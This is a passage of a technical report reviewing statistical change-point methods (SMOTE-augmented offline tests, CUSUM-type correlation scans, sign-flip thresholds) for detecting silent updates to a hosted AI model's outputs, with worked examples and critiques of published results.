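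Locating a late change has an additional problem. The weight in *U* is steeper than the weight in *w*, so the noise no longer contributes equally at every split and is greatest in the middle. For a change after 95 of 100 observations, the expected value of *U* for a changed pair peaks near observation 54. (This is calculated from the expectation formula, for Gaussian features and before any selection of pairs.)

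Li and Gao's remedy is SMOTE, the Synthetic Minority Over-sampling Technique. According to Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026), in *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, it dates from 2002 and was designed for classification problems in which one class has far fewer examples than the others. It creates a synthetic example by taking a real example *x<sub>i</sub>* from the rare class, choosing one of its five nearest neighbors *x<sub>j</sub>* in that class, and placing a new point somewhere on the line between them:

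$$x_{\text{new}}=x_i+\lambda(x_j-x_i),\qquad \lambda\sim \text{Uniform}(0,1)$$

Li and Gao treat the last tenth of the record, or less, as the rare class. They generate as many synthetic observations as that block contains, add them to the record and estimate the change point again, repeating until the estimate stops moving. These are the average estimates for a change at 95% of the record, converted from fractions to observation numbers:

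| Features | 100 observations (true change at 95) | 200 observations (true change at 190) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66 | 149 |
| 50 | 77 | 176 |
| 100 | 78 | 182 |
| 300 | 82 | 185 |
| 500 | 84 | 186 |

With 200 observations and at least 100 features, the estimates are quite good. With 100 observations, they are too early by 11 or more, even with 500 features. Much of the difference is probably because the longer record has ten real observations from after the change, while the shorter one has five.

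### Can interpolation add information?

SMOTE can't add information about the new system, because it computes each synthetic observation from two that the user already has. Blagus and Lusa (2013) showed in *SMOTE for high-dimensional class-imbalanced data* that, when there are many features, the synthetic points have the same average as the real ones but only two-thirds of the variance, and are strongly correlated with the real points that produced them. A *t*-test that treats the synthetic points as independent data gives p-values that are too small.

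The loss of variance affects correlations too. If neighbors behave like independent draws, which Blagus and Lusa found to be nearly true in high dimensions, the covariances also shrink to two-thirds. In a record standardized as a whole, synthetic points from a system with a correlation of 0.5 would then have an average product of about 0.33 (calculated here), so they lengthen the period after the change but dilute the change itself. If the block at the end of the record begins before the change, some synthetic points will be blends of old and new outputs. SMOTE also cannot produce more extreme outputs than it starts with. Sakho, Malherbe and Scornet (2024), in *Do we need rebalancing strategies?*, prove that its points stay within the convex hull of the original distribution, the smallest region without dents that contains it.

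Adding synthetic data probably improves the location estimates because lengthening the end of the record moves the change closer to the middle, where *U* works better. That amounts to giving the last observations more weight, which doesn't require synthetic data. In classification, Intharah and colleagues found no evidence that SMOTE's many variants beat simple class weighting and a tuned decision threshold with a strong classifier. For change points, a more direct fix might be to use the version of *U* from Dette and colleagues, which leaves out the products of observations with themselves and so removes the pull toward the middle. Nobody seems to have combined this version with Li and Gao's selection of pairs.

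I would be much more skeptical of the detection results.

Li and Gao report that, with SMOTE added, the test detected a change occurring 95% of the way through a 100-observation record in 67 to 91% of cases. Without SMOTE, it detected a change occurring 75% of the way through in only 50 to 67% of cases, even though those records had 25 observations after the change instead of five. Their algorithm adds synthetic data until the success rate stops rising across a set of simulated records that all contain a change. A user with one real record cannot calculate that rate. The paper also gives no false-alarm rate for unchanged records with SMOTE added, and the p-values in Blagus and Lusa are a good reason to expect more false alarms.

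Other researchers mostly avoid the ends of the record. Xu and colleagues search only between 10% and 90% of it, so their method can't place a change at 95%. For a hosted model, the simplest solution is to collect more outputs. If an update happened after 190 of 200 outputs, another 40 would put it at 79% of the record. This doesn't work for a change near the beginning, because the old system is no longer available to sample.

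### Gene expression and economic records

Li and Gao applied only the location procedure to real data. Their gene expression record came from blood samples of 110 patients with narrowed coronary arteries and 112 people without the condition. They put the patients first, so the true change point was after observation 110. The procedure found exactly that point with 200 or more genes but was off by 28 observations with 20 genes. The method of Dette and colleagues did not find the exact point with any number of genes.

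The economic record, FRED-MD, has no known correct date of change. The data were 127 monthly US indicators ending in July 2022. The procedure returned April 2020, at the start of the pandemic, when it was given the last 100, 130 or 150 months, and September 2008, during the financial crisis, when it was given the last 200. With only the last 50 months it returned October 2021, although that record also included April 2020. When a record contains several changes, a procedure that returns a single date can give a different one depending on where the record starts.

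Monthly economic figures also depend on the previous month's, whereas the detection simulations used independent observations. In a separate simulation where each observation included 80% of the previous one, the estimated locations of the change for 50 or more features were 55 to 56% of the way through the record instead of 50%. Li and Gao don't report how often the detection test raises false alarms on such data, so it is safer to space out requests or randomize their order to keep successive outputs as independent as possible.

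## Watching a live stream for a change in correlations

Li and Gao's test needs a finished record, so an update may be weeks old by the time the test can run. A live monitor checks after every output whether to raise an alarm. The best possible rule for this has existed since 1954, but it requires knowing exactly how the outputs behave before and after the change.

### Page's CUSUM

The original CUSUM, by the statistician E. S. Page, starts from two distributions: *f*<sub>0</sub> for observations before the change and *f*<sub>1</sub> for observations after it. Each new observation *x<sub>t</sub>* gets a score, which is positive if *x<sub>t</sub>* is more likely under *f*<sub>1</sub> and negative if it is more likely under *f*<sub>0</sub>. The rule keeps a running total of the scores, resets it to zero whenever it would turn negative, and raises an alarm when it reaches a threshold *b*:

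$$W_t=\max\left(0,\;W_{t-1}+\log\frac{f_1(x_t)}{f_0(x_t)}\right),\qquad W_0=0$$

In the earlier example of long answers and lists, 80% of answers matched (long with a list, or short without one) before the update and 50% matched after it. A matching answer therefore scores log(0.5/0.8), or −0.47, and a mismatched one scores log(0.5/0.2), or +0.92. The scores average −0.19 before the update, so the total keeps falling back to zero, and +0.22 after it, so the total climbs. *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019) explains that CUSUM works because the average score changes sign in this way, which happens for any two different distributions.

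The average score after the change is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, *D*(*f*<sub>1</sub>‖*f*<sub>0</sub>), a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. When the ARL is long, the detection delay is roughly

$$\text{delay}\approx\frac{\log(\text{ARL})}{D(f_1\,\|\,f_0)}$$

For an ARL of 4,400 answers, this gives about 38 answers, whereas the rule that tested separate batches of 100 needed 100 answers with the same ARL. Making false alarms ten times rarer would add only about 10 answers to the delay. (The figures in this example are calculated from the formulas.)

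No other rule can do much better. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) reviews a proof that, for long ARLs, no detector can have a shorter delay than the expression above. Gary Lorden showed in 1971 that Page's rule achieves the smallest possible worst-case delay as the ARL grows, according to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a survey of his work. *Asymptotically Optimal Change Detection for Unnormalized Pre- and Post-Change Distributions* (2024) recounts George Moustakides's 1986 proof that the rule is exactly optimal for every ARL.

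A user of a hosted model can't apply the rule directly. They can roughly estimate *f*<sub>0</sub> from reference data, although estimating the full distribution of fifty features would take an enormous sample. But *f*<sub>1</sub> depends on what the provider does next, and a wrong guess can make the monitor miss the update. If the update in the example strengthened the correlation from 0.6 to 0.9 instead of removing it, 95% of answers would match. The scores would then average −0.40, making an alarm even less likely than before the update.

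### Scanning for a change without knowing its form

Gao and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing correlation matrices, which requires no guess about the new system. Their procedure works as follows:

1. Compute a correlation matrix from the *H* reference observations.
2. When a new output arrives, compute another from the latest *n* observations.
3. Square the difference between the two correlations for every pair of features.
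4. Add up the squared differences, or take the largest, and multiply by *nH*/(*H*+*n*).
5. Do this for each *n* allowed by the window size *w*, and keep the highest result.
6. Raise an alarm if that result reaches a threshold.

Adding up the squared differences gives the sum statistic. With *ρ̂*<sub>0</sub> for the reference correlations and *ρ̂<sub>n</sub>* for those in the latest *n* observations, it is

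$$S_t^{\text{sum}}=\max_{1\le n\le w}\;\frac{nH}{H+n}\sum_{i<j}\bigl(\hat\rho_0(i,j)-\hat\rho_n(i,j)\bigr)^2$$

The max statistic has the same form, with the largest squared difference in place of the sum.

Here is one step worked by hand, using invented correlations among three features of each answer: its length, whether it has a list, and whether it contains code.

| Pair of features | 500 reference outputs | Latest 50 outputs | Squared difference |
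|---|---|---|---|
| Length and lists | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| Length and code | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Lists and code | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.09 |

The scale factor is 50 × 500/550, or about 45.5. The squared differences add up to 0.25, so the sum statistic for this stretch is 11.4. If nothing had changed, three Gaussian features with these reference correlations would give a sum statistic of about 2.4 on average. The largest squared difference is 0.16, so the max statistic is 7.3. The monitor would repeat the calculation for the other stretches and compare the highest values with the thresholds.

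The scale factor cancels the effect of sample size on the noise, as the weights in Li and Gao's test do, which keeps the shortest stretches from dominating. It never exceeds *H*, however many new outputs arrive. With only 100 reference outputs, the differences in the table would give 8.3 and 5.3 instead of 11.4 and 7.3.

This procedure is a CUSUM-type scan, which is related to Page's recursion but not the same. Page's total, whenever it is positive, equals the highest sum of scores over all possible starting points. But Page's rule stores only one number, while the scan has to keep the recent observations and recompute up to *w* correlation matrices for every output. This computation is trivial for someone who queries an endpoint once an hour. Someone who queries more often could run the scan only at intervals, or check only the full window each time. More importantly, the optimality proofs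 for Page's rule don't apply to the scan.

### Changes in many correlations or in a few

The sum statistic suits dense changes, which affect a large share of the correlations, and the max statistic suits sparse changes, which affect only a few.

The published thresholds show why. For 50 features, a window of 20, 100 reference observations and an ARL of 50,000, Gao and colleagues obtained thresholds of 1,360 for the sum statistic and 19.2 for the max statistic. There are 1,225 pairs of features, and each contributes about 1 to the sum when nothing has changed, so noise alone brings the sum to around 1,225. If one correlation moves from −0.3 to 0.9, a full window adds about 24 to that pair's value. This is enough to push the max statistic over its threshold but would usually be lost in the sum. If instead every correlation moves by 0.2, each pair gains only 0.7, which barely affects the max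 statistic, while the sum rises by more than 800. (These effects are calculated from the definitions.)

Replacing a model would probably cause a dense change. An edit to one formatting instruction in a system prompt might cause a sparse one. Since the user can't know in advance, Gao and colleagues also combine the two statistics, dividing each by its own threshold:

$$S_t^{c}=\max\left(\frac{S_t^{\text{sum}}}{b_1},\;\frac{S_t^{\max}}{b_2}\right)$$

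The combined monitor raises an alarm as soon as either the max statistic or the sum statistic reaches its threshold. In tests on 60 features, the changes involved from one to 190 of the 1,770 correlations. The max statistic did well on the sparsest changes and the sum statistic on the denser ones. The combined monitor detected sparse changes faster than the max statistic alone, and detected the others about as fast as the sum statistic.

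That comparison slightly favors the combination, because each threshold was set to give its monitor an ARL of 100,000 by itself, and two monitors running together produce more false alarms than one. If their false alarms were independent, the combined ARL would be about 50,000. A user who wants to keep the original ARL has to raise both thresholds, which delays detection.

The max statistic also identifies the pair of features that set off the alarm. With the sum statistic, the user has to rank the differences afterward.

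### Simulated delays and the delay formula

The main simulations used 50 to 300 features, windows of 20 to 60 and 100 reference observations. The features started out uncorrelated, and then the correlations rose either among all the features (to the same value of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.8) or among only half of them. Each average delay comes from 1,000 runs, and the ARLs ranged from 100 to 100,000. Larger changes took less time to detect. Widening the window from 20 to 50 made little difference when all the correlations rose to 0.5.

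Gao and colleagues also derive a formula for the delay. For a high threshold *b* and a sufficiently long window,

$$\text{delay}\approx\frac{b}{\Delta}$$

For the sum statistic, Δ is the sum of the squared changes in the true correlations, and for the max statistic it is the largest squared change. The formula can be checked against the two delays given in the paper's text, both for Gaussian data with 50 features. The first two columns of numbers below were calculated for this report, using an ARL of 100,000 for the optimal CUSUM and the published threshold of 1,360 for the formula.

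| What changes | Optimal CUSUM | Formula | Reported delay, sum statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,225 correlations, from 0 to 0.5 | 1 | 4 | 47.2 |
| 300 of the correlations, from 0 to 0.5 | 2 | 18 | 75.6 |

In the first row, Δ is 1,225 × 0.25, or about 306, so the formula predicts a delay of 1,360/306, or about 4 observations. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is 15.4, so an optimal CUSUM with the same features would usually raise an alarm at the first new observation. The reported delay is more than ten times the predicted delay and more than forty times the optimum.

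The derivation simplifies in two ways. It treats the scale factor as *n*, which is accurate only when the reference data far outnumber the new observations, and it leaves out the noise in the estimated correlations. Neither simplification explains the gap. The predicted delay is so short that the scale factor hardly matters, and including the noise would shorten the prediction further, to about 2 observations, because noise also pushes the statistic toward the threshold.

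The reported average delay of 47 observations is hard to reconcile even with the definition of the statistic. Every simulated change happens at the first live observation, so after 20 observations a window of 20 contains only data from after the change. By then the change alone should bring the sum statistic to about 5,100, nearly four times the threshold. A delay of 47 would mean that the monitor typically raised no alarm for more than two full windows.

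The delay of 47.2 seems unlikely to be a misprint, because the axis of the corresponding plot runs to 50. The simulations may have used a different threshold or scaling from those in the paper, but Gao and colleagues don't link to any code that would confirm this.

This undermines the claim that the method is nearly optimal, at least for dense changes. In the abstract of the 2025 version, Gao and colleagues write that the delays "have slopes similar to that of the optimal exact CUSUM test". The slope is the rate at which the delay grows with the logarithm of the ARL. In the first row of the table, the optimal delay grows by only about half an observation as the ARL goes from 100 to 100,000. Another test's delay could grow at the same rate and still always be 46 observations longer.

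For sparse changes, they describe the max statistic's delays as comparable to those of the exact CUSUM. In their simulated case with 50 features, the pairwise correlations among three features change from −0.3 to 0.9. Their formula predicts a delay of about 13 observations, while the optimal CUSUM would need about 3 (both figures calculated for this report).

At one output an hour, collecting 4 observations takes four hours, while collecting 47 takes almost two days. A user who needs to know the delay should simulate it with their own features and thresholds rather than rely on the formula.

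### Choosing the window and the reference sample

A longer window can detect smaller changes but takes more computation. In a supplementary simulation, Gao and colleagues tried windows of 5 to 50 observations. All of them did well when the ARL was short. As the ARL increased, the delays for the smallest windows grew much faster, roughly quadratically. Changes confined to half the features needed longer windows than changes in all of them. In their theory, the window should be at least *b*/Δ, which is of limited help when the size of the change isn't known in advance.

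The size of the reference sample may matter more. Suppose the max statistic has to detect a change of 0.5 in a single correlation, with a threshold of 19.2. With 100 reference outputs, the window would need about 330 new outputs for the expected signal alone to reach the threshold. With 500, it would need only about 90. If there were only 100 reference outputs, the expected signal from a change of less than 0.44 would stay below the threshold however long the window was. (These figures are calculated from the statistic's definition and hold the threshold fixed, although a longer window would probably raise it.) Reference outputs are easy to collect, but only before an update, so it makes sense to start with a large sample.

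### Knockoffs

Correlation estimates from short windows are erratic, and Gao and colleagues try to steady them by adding synthetic observations. One version uses SMOTE, the interpolation method from Li and Gao's test. The other uses knockoffs, which Rina Foygel Barber and Emmanuel Candès introduced in 2015 for selecting variables truly related to an outcome. In that setting, a knockoff is an artificial variable that imitates the correlations of the real ones but has no connection with the outcome.

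Here, *X* is a table with one row per feature and one column per output in the window. The knockoff outputs are

$$X_{\text{knockoff}}=X\bigl(I-\Sigma^{-1}\operatorname{diag}(z)\bigr)+UC,\qquad \Sigma=X^{\top}X$$

The first term mixes the real outputs together. The second adds components in directions where none of the real outputs lie, so the method works only when *p* is greater than 2*w* + 2. With 50 features, the window can't exceed 23. The matrix *C* and the numbers in *z* ensure that the knockoffs have the same Σ as the real outputs.

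The construction doesn't preserve *XX*<sup>⊤</sup>, which the correlations between features depend on, although Gao and colleagues conclude that the knockoffs have the same correlation structure as the data. With the table arranged this way, Σ records how similar the outputs are to one another. With 50 uncorrelated features and a window of 20, knockoffs reduced the average error of the estimated correlation matrix only slightly, from 11.35 to 11.21, and SMOTE increased it to 11.94.

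Even so, both versions had shorter delays than the plain sum statistic in the main simulations, and knockoffs had the shortest. This is probably because every stretch in the scan includes all the synthetic observations, which makes the statistic less erratic on short stretches. In a simulation without a change, the highest value of the plain statistic came from the longest stretch at 362 of 999 time points. With SMOTE this rose to 919, and with knockoffs to all 999. If the longest stretch always gives the highest value, scanning the others adds little, and checking only the full window might bring much of the same benefit without synthetic data.

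The synthetic observations also have a drawback that doesn't appear in the simulations. They come from the whole window, and just after a real update most of the window still predates it, so every stretch would include synthetic data based largely on the old system. In the simulations the change comes at the very start, so the window never contains old data.

### El Niño

Both applications to real data use a simplified sum statistic that covers only the full window. The scale factor is then constant, so the statistic omits it.

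For El Niño, Gao and colleagues used air temperatures at 207 grid points across the tropical Pacific and neighboring regions, recorded four times a month from 1974 to 2024. The window covered one year, and the reference data came from 1971 and 1974, when there was no El Niño. They divided the grid into 32 overlapping groups of 64 neighboring points, computed the statistic for each group and used the highest value.

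Unlike the rule described above, theirs raises an alarm when the statistic falls back below the threshold, because the stronger correlations that precede an El Niño tend to weaken sharply afterward. An alarm counts as correct if an El Niño begins within two years. By this standard, the method predicted 13 of 15 events, on average 14 months ahead, with no false alarms in 36 event-free years. Over 1981 to 2011 it predicted 8 of 9 events, while an earlier method based on correlations between locations predicted 6 of 9 and raised one false alarm. Finer grids of 442 and 1,675 points gave the same predictions.

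This is good evidence that correlations across a large system can give useful warning, but weaker evidence about the false-alarm rate. Gao and colleagues chose the threshold by cross-validation, so the historical record of El Niño events influenced it, although they found nearby thresholds gave similar results. The two-year allowance is also generous. If El Niño events began at random at the same average rate, about 44% of two-year periods would contain the start of one (calculated here). A user monitoring a hosted model would have no list of past silent updates to use in choosing a threshold.

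### Earthquakes

The second application is closer to ordinary detection because the times of the events are known. Thirteen sensors near Parkfield, California, recorded ground motion from 2 to 4 a.m. on December 23, 2004. Gao and colleagues reduced the record to about one observation per second and used the first 590 observations as reference data, with a 200-second window. They set the threshold using 50 sign-flipped copies, then raised it slightly so that the reference data would produce no false alarms.

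| Event in the earthquake catalog (seconds) | Alarm (seconds) | Delay (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 594 | 604 | 10 |
| 2,090 | 2,093 | 3 |
| 4,475 | 4,504 | 29 |
| 6,369 | 6,370 | 1 |

They report that Subspace-CUSUM, an earlier method that looks for a signal shared by several sensors, missed the event at 4,475 seconds and was 11 seconds slower to detect the first event. Subspace-CUSUM estimates the direction of the signal from a window of data, then accumulates evidence for it much as Page's rule does (*First-order optimal sequential subspace change-point detection*, 2018). In *Asynchronous Multi-Sensor Change-Point Detection for Seismic Tremors* (2019), a version that allows for the signal reaching the sensors at different times peaked at 603.6 seconds for the first event. In *High-dimensional, multiscale online changepoint detection* (2020), a detector designed for changes in averages raised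 its alarm at 603.8 seconds, so correlations offered no advantage in speed for that event.

The short delays also suggest that the statistic was responding partly to the strength of the shaking. One second after an event, only one or two of the 200 observations in the window are new, and they can change the correlations noticeably only if they are far larger than the rest. For example, if two unrelated sensors both record a single value ten standard deviations above normal, their correlation over the window rises from 0 to about 0.33 (calculated here). This sensitivity helps detect earthquakes, but with a hosted model, one garbled answer with extreme values on several features could look like an update.

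### Other online tests

Gao and colleagues describe their algorithms as the first to detect correlation changes in high-dimensional streams, but there are earlier candidates. *Quickest Detection for Changes in Maximal kNN Coherence of Random Matrices* (2015) presents a sequential test that tracks the largest correlation in each successive batch of data with far more features than observations. In *Robust quickest correlation change detection in high-dimensional random vectors* (2025), Alghamdi, Banerjee and Rajgopal also use the largest correlation, and allow the correlations to keep shifting after the change.

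Other tests look for changes in covariances, which include each feature's variance. The test by Lingjun Li and Jun Li in *Online Change-Point Detection in High-Dimensional Covariance Structure with Application to Dynamic Networks* allows successive observations to depend on one another, which would suit a monitor that cycles through a fixed list of prompts. The R package *onlineCOV* (2020), available on CRAN, implements the test.

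In *A spectral approach for online covariance change point detection*, Bao, Cheong and colleagues (2026) compared their newer test, which is based on the eigenvalues of two covariance matrices, with Li and Li's test and one by Valeriy Avanesov. They also published code for their test. In a 50-feature simulation that they call a correlation change, their test took about 6 observations to raise an alarm, Avanesov's took 9 to 11, and Li and Li's took 6 to 18.

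But the simulated change also doubled every feature's variance. The new test's delay was about 6 whether the strongest new correlations were 0.05 or 0.45 (calculated here from the simulated covariances), so the test was probably reacting to the variances. Bao and colleagues' theory supports this, because it predicts that for features that start out uncorrelated, the test is much slower when only the correlations change. Li and Li's test became faster as the correlations grew. Bao and colleagues cite the scan by Gao and colleagues but leave it out of the comparison.

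## Setting the alarm threshold by flipping signs

Both correlation tests raise an alarm when a statistic passes a threshold, so the user needs to know how large the statistic gets when nothing has changed. That depends on the features and how they vary, which nobody knows in advance for a new endpoint. Both methods therefore estimate the threshold from the user's own data by giving numbers random signs and recomputing the statistic, though they assign the signs differently. The version for a finished record works under conditions the user can largely arrange, but the version for a live stream, as published, fails when the features are correlated.

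### Flipping signs and shuffling time

Suppose a record has three outputs, each with two standardized features. The first column below lists invented original values, and the other columns show three ways to scramble them.

| | Original | Every entry gets its own sign | Each feature gets one sign | Outputs in a new order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First output | 1.2, 0.9 | −1.2, 0.9 | 1.2, −0.9 | −0.5, 0.2 |
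| Second output | −0.7, −1.1 | −0.7, 1.1 | −0.7, 1.1 | 1.2, 0.9 |
| Third output | −0.5, 0.2 | 0.5, 0.2 | −0.5, −0.2 | −0.7, −1.1 |

Li and Gao give each entry its own random sign without changing its size or its place in time. This removes the correlation between the features, because each product of two features is equally likely to be positive or negative.

Gao and colleagues draw one sign per feature and keep it for the whole stream. In the table, the second feature has a minus sign throughout, which reverses the correlation but doesn't weaken it.

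Shuffling the outputs leaves each one intact, so the correlations over the whole record stay the same. If the model was updated partway through the record, shuffling spreads the old and new outputs evenly across the record, which removes the difference between earlier and later correlations.

### The origin in principal component analysis

Sign flipping comes from principal component analysis, which summarizes many features with a few components. The analyst has to decide how many components reflect real structure. A popular method is parallel analysis, which John Horn introduced in 1965. It keeps only the components that are stronger than those found in comparison data made of pure noise. Analysts usually make this data by shuffling each feature's values separately, which breaks the links between features.

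Hong, Sheng and Dobriban (2020), in *Selecting the number of components in PCA via random signflips*, showed that this shuffling can select the wrong number of components when some entries are noisier than others. In an example with one real component, it selected eleven. Their alternative randomly flips the signs of entries, which leaves the noisy entries in place, and it correctly selected one component in the same example.

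They also proved an error bound that holds at any sample size. Suppose the data are pure noise, with independent entries that are each as likely to equal *x* as −*x*. Randomly flipping signs then leaves the distribution of the data unchanged. If the analyst makes *q* flipped copies and accepts a component only when the original data give a larger value than every copy, the chance of a false positive is at most 1/(*q*+1).

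This guarantee only partly carries over to change detection. The null hypothesis in principal component analysis is that the features are unrelated, whereas in change detection it is that their relationships, whatever they are, have stayed the same. Flipping signs produces data with no relationships between features, so it matches the change-detection null hypothesis only when the features were uncorrelated to begin with.

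### Flipping every entry of a finished record

Li and Gao make 30 flipped copies of the record and compute *w*, their weighted average of squared correlation differences, for every pair of features in every copy. The threshold is the largest *w* across all the copies.

If the features are independent and symmetric around zero, the original and its copies are 31 interchangeable records. Each is equally likely to contain the highest *w*, so the original exceeds the threshold with probability 1/31, or 3.2%. This roughly matches the 1 to 3% in Li and Gao's simulations.

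The number of copies therefore sets the false-alarm rate. Li and Gao recommend about 30 because the share of unchanged records that pass the test rises quickly at first and then levels off. This curve follows from the 1/(*q*+1) rule, under which 83% pass with 5 copies, 91% with 10, 97% with 30 and 99% with 100. Making 100 copies just to get a steadier threshold would also make changes harder to detect. Choosing the error rate first is better. With 999 copies, taking the largest *w* from each copy and using the 50th-highest of those values as the threshold gives a 5% false-alarm rate.

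Repeating the test increases the risk of a false alarm. A user who ran it every week for a year, on a fresh record and with 30 copies each time, would have an 82% chance of at least one false alarm (calculated here).

With this method, the user doesn't need a period known to be free of updates. When Li and Gao simulated 100 features whose correlations all rose from 0 to 0.5, the values of *w* in the flipped copies were very similar to those from an unchanged record, because the flips had removed the correlations and therefore the change in them.

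### When the finished-record threshold is too high or too low

Features measured on the same text usually correlate, which makes the threshold too high. Let *ρ* be the average product of two features and *β* the average squared product. For an unchanged pair, the noise in *w* averages *β* − *ρ*² in the original data. Flipping signs reduces *ρ* to zero but doesn't change *β*, so the noise in the copies averages *β*, which is *ρ*² higher than in the original data.

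For Gaussian features with a correlation of 0.5, the noise is 1.25 in the original and 1.5 in the copies. If 100 features all correlated at that level, the false-alarm rate would fall from 3.2% to at most about 0.4%, and detecting a given change would take roughly 20% more outputs. This calculation uses the large-sample distribution of *w*. The gap can be much wider for yes-or-no features. If two such features each occur in half the outputs and have a correlation of 0.9, the noise is 0.19 in the original and 1 in the copies.

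A threshold that is too high only delays detection, but dependence between successive outputs causes false alarms. Suppose each feature carries over 80% of its previous value, as in the simulation Li and Gao used to test their location estimates. For two features that are independent of each other, the products then have a correlation of 0.8², or 0.64, from one output to the next, and 0.64<sup>*k*</sup> at a distance of *k* outputs. Over a long record, this multiplies the noise in *w* by

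$$1+2\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}0.64^k=\frac{1+0.64}{1-0.64}\approx 4.6$$

The random signs remove the correlation between successive products, so the copies contain none of this extra noise. With 100 features, the threshold would still be about 11, while the largest *w* in an unchanged record would typically be around 36. More than 200 of the 4,950 pairs would exceed the threshold. Even if each feature carried over only 30% of its previous value, the false-alarm rate would rise from 3% to roughly 17% (calculated here for long records).

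Separate calls to an endpoint should be nearly independent, so dependence this strong is unlikely unless the user introduces it, for example by sending prompts in a fixed order or treating each turn of a conversation as a separate output. Serving conditions that drift over the day can also create dependence, and are harder to avoid.

The third problem, which is easy to fix, is that Li and Gao's algorithm flips the signs of the raw data before standardizing it. This works only if each feature's average is already close to zero. Log probabilities are never positive, so their averages can be far from zero. A log probability that averages −5 and varies by about 0.1 becomes a number close to either 5 or −5, and after standardization almost none of its original variation remains. If two such features are Gaussian and correlate at 0.9, the noise in *w* is 1.81 in the original data but almost exactly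 1 in the flipped copies, so the threshold is much too low.

How we code yes-or-no features matters for the same reason. In the earlier example of long answers and lists, which correlate at 0.6, scoring each feature as −1 or +1 gives the copies an expected *w* of 1. Scoring it as 0 or 1 gives 1.6, although the correlation and its real noise haven't changed. Subtracting each feature's average before flipping removes both problems. The 1/31 rule is then only approximate, because the averages are estimates and features such as word counts are skewed.

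### Holding one sign per feature in a live stream

To set the threshold for their live monitor, Gao and colleagues run *q* trials on a sequence of *M* observations. In each trial, they draw one random sign per feature, multiply that feature by its sign throughout the sequence, and run the monitor on the result. They choose the threshold that gives these runs the desired ARL. Their simulations used 1,000 trials on sequences of 1,000 observations.

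Holding each feature's sign fixed across the window preserves any dependence between successive outputs, which flipping each entry separately would destroy. But it also preserves the magnitudes of the correlations and can change only their direction. If features *i* and *j* have signs *r<sub>i</sub>* and *r<sub>j</sub>*, their correlation in the window changes from *ρ̂<sub>n</sub>* to *r<sub>i</sub>r<sub>j</sub>ρ̂<sub>n</sub>*. The effect on the threshold depends on the reference data.

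The published algorithm takes the reference correlations as a fixed input and doesn't flip them. When a pair's two signs differ, as they do for half the pairs on average, the monitor compares a reference correlation near *ρ* with a window correlation near −*ρ*. The squared difference is about (2*ρ*)², although nothing has changed.

With 50 features, a window of 20 and 100 reference outputs, the scale factor is 16.7. If every correlation were 0.5, about 612 pairs would each add about 16.7 to the sum statistic, or about 10,200 in total, compared with the published threshold of 1,360 for uncorrelated features. A real update that reduced every correlation from 0.5 to zero would add only about 5,100, so a monitor with the inflated threshold would miss it.

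One near-duplicate pair is enough to spoil the max statistic. If word count and character count correlate at 0.95, flipping one of them adds about 60, compared with a published threshold of 19.2. An update that completely broke the link between them would add 15. How far this pair raises the threshold depends on how the user estimates the ARL, which the algorithm leaves open. An ARL of 50,000 is far longer than a sequence of 1,000, so averaging the observed run lengths won't work. One reasonable approach is to let about 2% of the trials produce an alarm within 1,000 outputs. The near-duplicate pair has opposite signs in half the trials, so under that rule it would determine the threshold. (All these figures are calculated from the published definitions.)

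The obvious repair is to flip the reference data with the same signs. But then

$$\bigl(r_ir_j\hat\rho_0-r_ir_j\hat\rho_n\bigr)^2=\bigl(\hat\rho_0-\hat\rho_n\bigr)^2$$

because *r<sub>i</sub>r<sub>j</sub>* is either 1 or −1, and its square is always 1. Every trial reproduces the original statistic exactly. A thousand trials contain no more information than the unflipped sequence, and 1,000 outputs can't directly reveal how often a monitor with an ARL of 50,000 would raise a false alarm.

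When the true correlations are zero, the published version does give some variation between trials, because the estimated correlations are never exactly zero. Expanding the square gives

$$\bigl(\hat\rho_0-r_ir_j\hat\rho_n\bigr)^2=\hat\rho_0^2+\hat\rho_n^2-2r_ir_j\hat\rho_0\hat\rho_n$$

Only the last term changes with the signs. For uncorrelated Gaussian features, 100 reference outputs and a full window of 20, it accounts for 28% of the variance. The sum statistics from two trials on the same data therefore have a correlation of about 0.72, and 1,000 such trials estimate the statistic's average only about as precisely as 1.4 independent sequences would (calculated here).

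Gao and colleagues give two arguments for the method. One is a lemma that two copies of an observation with independently drawn signs are uncorrelated. The lemma is correct, but they wrongly infer from it that the trials are weakly dependent, or fully independent if the data are Gaussian. If a Gaussian feature has the value 1.3, it is either 1.3 or −1.3 in every copy, so its absolute value in one copy determines its absolute value in all the others. Being uncorrelated guarantees independence for *jointly* Gaussian variables, but the copies are not jointly Gaussian. The lemma also doesn't cover products of features, which the monitor's statistic depends on.

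The other argument is a simulation with 50 features, in which the original and flipped data gave statistics with almost identical distributions. The simulated features were uncorrelated Gaussian variables, whose distribution does not change when any of their signs are flipped, so the simulation could not have exposed the problem with correlated features.

The El Niño and earthquake results are also inconclusive, because Gao and colleagues used the data to adjust both thresholds. Giving every entry its own sign, in both the reference data and the stream, would avoid the false (2*ρ*)² term. The threshold would still be conservative, because for Gaussian features with a correlation of 0.5, the squared differences in the flipped data would have about 2.7 times the real noise (calculated here).

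### A formula for the average run length

Gao and colleagues also derive a formula that gives the threshold without any sign flips. It starts from the fact that successive windows share most of their outputs. Two statistics computed *s* observations apart have a correlation of about 1 − *s*/*w* when *s* is much smaller than the window size *w*. The derivation treats the statistic as a Gaussian process with this correlation and calculates how often it crosses a high threshold *b*:

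$$\text{ARL}\approx\frac{\tfrac12\sqrt{2\pi/\kappa}\;e^{\kappa/2}}{\displaystyle\int_{\xi_1}^{\xi_2}y\,\zeta^2(y)\,dy},\qquad \kappa=\frac{(b-\mu)^2}{\sigma^2}$$

Here *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of the statistic when nothing has changed, so *κ* is the squared distance from the mean to the threshold, measured in standard deviations. The limits of the integral are *ξ*<sub>1</sub> = 2*b*/(*σ*√*w*) and *ξ*<sub>2</sub> = 2*b*/*σ*. The statistic moves in steps and usually overshoots the threshold, and the function *ζ* corrects for this. The ARL grows roughly as *e*<sup>*κ*/2</sup>, so small errors in *b*, *μ* or *σ* can change it a lot.

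They compared the formula's thresholds with simulated ones for 50 uncorrelated features, a window of 20 and 100 reference observations.

| Intended ARL | Sum, simulated | Sum, formula | Max, simulated | Max, formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1,327 | 1,339 | 17.3 | 16.7 |
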